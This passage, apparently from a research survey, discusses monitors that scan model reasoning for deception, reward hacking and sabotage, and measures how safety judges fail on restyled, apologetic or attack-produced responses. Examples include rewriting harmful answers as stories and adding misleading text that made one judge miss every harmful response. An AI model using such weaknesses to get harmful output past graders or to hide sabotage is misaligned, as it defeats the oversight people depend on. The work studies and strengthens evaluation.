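Difficult negatives also occur in the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Developers can use a monitor to check this reasoning for signs of misbehavior. For example, a model working on a programming task might write, "I could make the tests pass by editing them, but that would be cheating." A monitor that reacts to any mention of cheating will flag this sentence, even though the model is declining to cheat.

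*OwlSight* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a monitor on many examples of this kind. The monitor reads a description of a behavior and a model's reasoning, then decides whether the model acted on the behavior. The difficult negatives are passages that notice, mention, plan or refuse the behavior without carrying it out. In one, a model recognizes an opportunity for an unauthorized side task but decides not to proceed. A passage can be positive even if the attempt fails. For example, working out a concrete way to plant a hidden fault in a program counts as sabotage whether or not it succeeds. Labelers therefore have to distinguish a vague plan from a concrete step, and they could easily disagree.

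The table shows the negatives for three behaviors and the monitor's test results. The score is the share of positives the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negatives it leaves unflagged, times 100. A monitor that catches 70% of positives and leaves 70% of negatives unflagged scores 49, and guessing scores 25. In each cell, the first score is for a description of a specific act and the second is for a general description of the behavior.

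| | Deception | Reward hacking | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult negatives in training | 44 | 216 | 500 |
| Ordinary negatives in training | 786 | 612 | 500 |
| OwlSight (Qwen, 4B) | 49 / 46 | 18 / 41 | 86 / 66 |
| Same training data, Qwen 9B | 47 / 39 | 36 / 19 | 84 / 59 |
| Same training data, Llama 3B | 63 / 60 | 40 / 43 | 95 / 95 |
| Best of eight other models | 65 / 65 | 44 / 58 | 95 / 98 |

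Across all 11 behaviors tested, OwlSight averaged 69.6 on specific descriptions and 66.8 on general ones, compared with 68.3 and 55.1 for the best of the other models. Deception, reward hacking and sabotage are among its weaker areas relative to those models.

The other results don't support blaming the deception result on that behavior's small number of difficult negatives (44, or 5% of its negatives). The Llama monitor trained on the same examples and scored 14 points higher on both kinds of description. Reward hacking had almost five times as many difficult negatives as deception, yet OwlSight scored lower on it. The eight other models had none of this training, and their best scores were also highest for sabotage and lowest for reward hacking, so the tests probably differ in difficulty. Yan and colleagues did not vary the number of difficult negatives, and their deception test contains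 only 173 passages of reasoning. The counts for reward hacking are also uncertain, because another table in the paper lists 913 negatives instead of 828.

Yan and colleagues' labeling method may explain why there are so few difficult negatives for deception. A language model judged the passages, people reviewed the difficult cases, and the team discarded any passage without a stable label. Discarding these passages keeps the labels clean, but it probably removes a larger share of near misses than of ordinary negatives.

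OwlSight also uses a single threshold for every behavior. Another of Yan and colleagues' tests suggests that this can cause errors even when the monitor ranks cases correctly. In 218 comparisons, they gave the monitor reasoning that contained sabotage, once with a description of that act and once with a description of a different one. The correct description scored higher in 99% of the comparisons. But the correct descriptions averaged 1.00 and the wrong ones 0.83, so a threshold that suits other behaviors could easily flag both. In the same test for sycophancy, where a model gives in to a user's opinion, the wrong description averaged only 0.007.

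The types of sabotage negative that Yan and colleagues use may explain the difference. They list ordinary reasoning and reasoning that considers sabotage without carrying it out, but not reasoning that carries out a different act of sabotage. This gap does little harm if the monitor only has to raise an alarm, because a different act of sabotage should raise one too. A developer who needs to know which act took place could pair each sabotage example with descriptions of acts it does not contain. These negatives would need no new reasoning text, and most of their labels would be easy to check.

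## What errors do safety graders make on unfamiliar responses?

Safety evaluations usually report a rate, such as the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. To measure this share, researchers send the model a list of harmful requests and count the responses that a grader judges harmful. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced one widely used grader, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, in *HarmBench*, a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviors. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) reproduces the grader's prompt. Under this prompt, responses do not count as harmful if they are vague, very short, or only discuss the behavior.

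The grader's mistakes affect the rate in two ways. If h is the true share of harmful responses, m the share of harmful responses that the grader misses, and f the share of harmless ones that it flags, then

reported rate = h · (1 − m) + (1 − h) · f

Suppose 20% of a model's responses are harmful, and the grader misses 5% of those and raises no false alarms. It reports a harmful rate of 19%. A new version of the model gives harmful responses just as often but in a different style, and the grader misses 29% of them. The reported rate falls by a quarter, to 14.2%, though the model is no safer. If the grader also flags 10% of harmless responses, these false alarms raise the two figures to 27% and 22.2%.

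The choice of grader can matter more than the choice of model. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 responses from HarmBench's validation data. The last column is calculated from Gao's figures.

| Judge | Harm missed | Flags that were correct | Rate the judge would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (majority of three) | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench judge | 2.6% | 83.5% | 53% |
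| Phi-3.5-mini | 35.2% | 81.0% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.6% | 94.0% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 94.1% | 88.9% | 3% |

The last three are small general-purpose models given a short prompt that Gao did not tune, so larger models might do much better. The HarmBench judge had an advantage because its developers used these validation data to track its progress during training.

### The same answer told as a story

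Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, measured how changing only the style of a response affects safety judges. They took 100 responses, half of them labeled harmful by a majority of three people, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a formal news item and a story. New human labels for the rewrites matched the old ones at least 99% of the time. The table shows how four fine-tuned safety judges did on the originals and the stories.

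| Judge | Harm missed, original | Harm missed, story | False alarms, original | False alarms, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench judge | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

Three of the judges became less likely to flag any response, harmful or not, much as they would with a higher threshold. Llama Guard became slightly more likely to flag responses. Bulleted lists changed each judge's accuracy by only one or two points.

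If 20% of a model's responses were harmful, the HarmBench judge's error rates would produce a reported rate of 35.2% in the original style and 24.0% in the story style. Both figures are too high, but the model would appear about a third less harmful in the story style.

Each percentage for missed harm is based on only 50 responses. The HarmBench judge missed 12 more of them when they were written as stories, which is probably too many to be due to chance, while WildGuard missed only five more. Eiras and colleagues also added text designed to mislead the judges, and two such additions made WildGuard miss all 50 harmful responses.

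### Apologies, order and agreement with people

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 general-purpose models from 2023 and 2024 as safety judges. The models had instructions and examples in the prompt but were not fine-tuned for judging safety. They compared pairs of responses and chose the safer one or a tie. Trained annotators labeled the 2,303 pairs, which covered subjects such as misinformation and self-harm.

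In one test, the judges compared a response with a copy that began "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" but was otherwise identical. The correct verdict is a tie. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant subtracted the share of comparisons the apologetic copy lost from the share it won. The difference was 97 points for GPT-4 Turbo and 83 for GPT-4o, but −49 for Command R, which penalized the apology.

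A more realistic test compared responses from two different models. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added the apology to all of one model's responses, its win rate changed by more than 2 points under nine of the 11 judges, and by 15 points under GPT-4 Turbo. Swapping the order of the two responses had a larger effect, up to 29 points. An invented source lowered win rates by up to 8 points, and longer wording had little effect. The apology probably had less effect here because responses from different models also differ in content, which the judge can use to choose between them.

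Agreement with people was a poor guide to which judges would resist the apology.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Net preference for the apologetic copy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 71% | 66 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67% | 97 |
| Command R Plus | 62% | −2 |

Safe responses often begin with an apology, so the judgments of a judge that relies on apologies will match people's on ordinary data. The tests described earlier are designed to detect this kind of shortcut in reward models. Robustness to one cue also did not guarantee robustness to another, since reversing the order shifted Command R Plus's win rates by 13 points.

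The agreement figures may understate the judges' ability. When two responses were equally safe, annotators were encouraged to pick the better-written one, while the judges were prompted to declare a tie.

### Responses produced under attack

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) tested judges on responses from models under attack, which safety evaluations often have to grade. They attacked four open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using five common methods that repeat, reword or extend a harmful request until the model complies. StrongREJECT, a fine-tuned judge, scored the responses, and people labeled 6,642 of those it had flagged. The human labelers judged only 1,437 (22%) harmful.

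The researchers then tested four other fine-tuned judges (the HarmBench judge, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge) on a subset of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the responses were to direct requests, the HarmBench judge was right on 45% of those from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Changing the threshold would not have helped much. On the Llama model's responses, JailJudge's ROC-AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is guessing.

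These figures cover only the responses that StrongREJECT flagged, which are harder to judge than the rest of an attack's output. Suppose an attack yields 1,000 responses and StrongREJECT flags 100. A judge that is right on 55% of those and on 99% of the rest, which are mostly plain refusals, has an overall accuracy of 94.6%. A judge can therefore perform near chance on the flagged responses and still show the high agreement that developers report. The selection also excludes any harmful response that StrongREJECT missed, so the study is better evidence about false alarms than about missed harm.

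Some of these errors may come from different definitions of harm. The annotators counted partial compliance with incomplete instructions as harmful, while the HarmBench judge's prompt excludes vague answers. Judges also recognize explicit violence better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, according to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026).

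False alarms especially affect attack success rates because evaluators often count a request as a success if the judge flags any one of many responses. A rare error can become likely over enough attempts, as in best-of-n selection. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, an attack that could make up to 10,000 attempts per request had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after they corrected for false alarms. They recommend collecting several flagged responses to each request instead of stopping at the first.

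### Panels of judges

A panel of judges should help if its members make different mistakes. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tried three panels that decided by majority vote. The best combined Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, partly because the last two had opposite preferences about the order of responses. This panel was much less sensitive to surface cues than most single judges, but apologies and response order still affected its verdicts. It agreed with people 70% of the time, about the same as the best single judge.

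A vote among judges can cancel out opposite biases, but not biases the judges share. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, three of the judges were right on 51% to 59% of responses overall, but on only 17% to 30% of those that all the other judges got wrong. The judges could therefore all agree and still be wrong.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on this problem, using tasks about whether one sentence follows from another and not safety data. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth

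k / [1 + (k − 1) · φ]

independent votes. Nine judges from seven model families had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes them worth 2.18 votes. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member, and on a second dataset it did worse than its best member (77.7% against 84.2%). *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found much the same on seven other datasets, where no panel was reliably better than the most accurate single judge.

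### Correcting the rate

Evaluators can also leave the judge alone and correct its figures. Solving the earlier formula for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to LLM judges:

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

In the opening example, the reported rate for the new style was 14.2%. With the correct miss rate of 29%, the formula recovers the true rate of 20%. But an evaluator who had measured the miss rate on the old style would use 5% and get 14.9%. The correction therefore needs human labels for the new responses, an expense that using a judge was supposed to avoid.

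*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a judge's error rates can differ greatly between models. On biology questions, the denominator 1 − m − f for one judge was 0.18 with one model's answers and 0.53 with another's. Using the same error rates for both models made the better one appear worse in the corrected comparison, with high apparent confidence. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within their permitted limits, gives corrected rates only as a check beside the uncorrected ones.

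Gao and Schwinn and colleagues use a simpler correction, multiplying the reported rate by the share of flags that are correct. This corrects for false alarms but not for missed harm. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) deals with missed cases by treating its rates as lower bounds and comparing groups by their odds ratios. These ratios are nearly unaffected by missed cases if the behavior is rare and the judge misses the same share in each group. The shares will differ if the judge misses more harm in stories and one group tells more of them. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that when a judge misses most of what it should catch, a reported rate near zero gives almost no information about the true rate.

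Changing the judge's prompt has had mixed results. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, including recent general-purpose models and three trained for safety. Explaining new slang and events in the prompt raised the average F1 score by 0.06 on 194 English requests that mentioned them. But when the prompt gave a new definition of unsafe, the judges mostly kept to the boundary they had learned in training. They might also fail to follow an instruction to ignore style, though the study did not test this.

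### The untested link to training negatives

*Know Thy Judge*, *Safer or Luckier?* and *A Coin Flip for Safety* test finished graders. None of them varies the negatives used to train a grader, so they cannot show that the choice of negatives caused the errors. The graders in *Safer or Luckier?* were not trained to judge safety, so their errors are even harder to link to a particular set of negatives. The other two studies use fine-tuned graders but do not describe the harmless examples those graders were trained on.

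Mazeika and colleagues trained the HarmBench judge in 15 rounds. In each round, they generated 10,000 to 15,000 responses, had GPT-4 label them, and added to the training data those on which GPT-4 and the current judge disagreed. The new negatives were therefore responses that the judge had flagged as harmful but GPT-4 had labeled harmless. They also tested the judge on refusals followed by harmful content, ordinary harmless text, and harmful text that answered a different request. The judge classified 93% to 98% of each group correctly.

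The HarmBench judge's later results fit this history. When Gao added a refusal sentence before harmful responses that each judge had caught, the HarmBench judge changed its verdict on 0.4% of them, compared with 39% to 88% for the three general-purpose models. Mazeika and colleagues did not include stories among the groups they checked, and on stories the judge missed three times as much harm as before. But this is one judge, and it differs from the others in much more than its training examples.

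An imbalance in the training data could produce such an error, judging by the log ratio from the section on safety classifiers. Suppose 10% of the harmless training texts are stories but only 1% of the harmful ones are, and that style is otherwise unrelated to content. Telling a harmful answer as a story then lowers its score by log 10, or 2.3. This reduces an estimated probability of harm of 88% to about 42%, so a classifier with a 50% threshold lets the answer through. The reduction depends on the ratio of the two percentages, so too few harmful stories can cause the same error as too many harmless ones.

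To test this directly, researchers could train one base model on four training sets of the same size: one with no stories, one whose stories are all harmless, one whose stories are all harmful, and one with equal numbers of each. If the log ratio predicts the classifier's errors well, harmless stories alone should make it miss more harmful ones, harmful stories alone should make it flag more harmless ones, and the balanced set should avoid both errors. The researchers would need human labels for the same answers written plainly, as stories, and in a style absent from all four sets, to see whether any benefit carries over to new styles. They would also need far more than 50 harmful responses, because at a miss rate of 36%, the 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points with 50 responses and 3 with 1,000.
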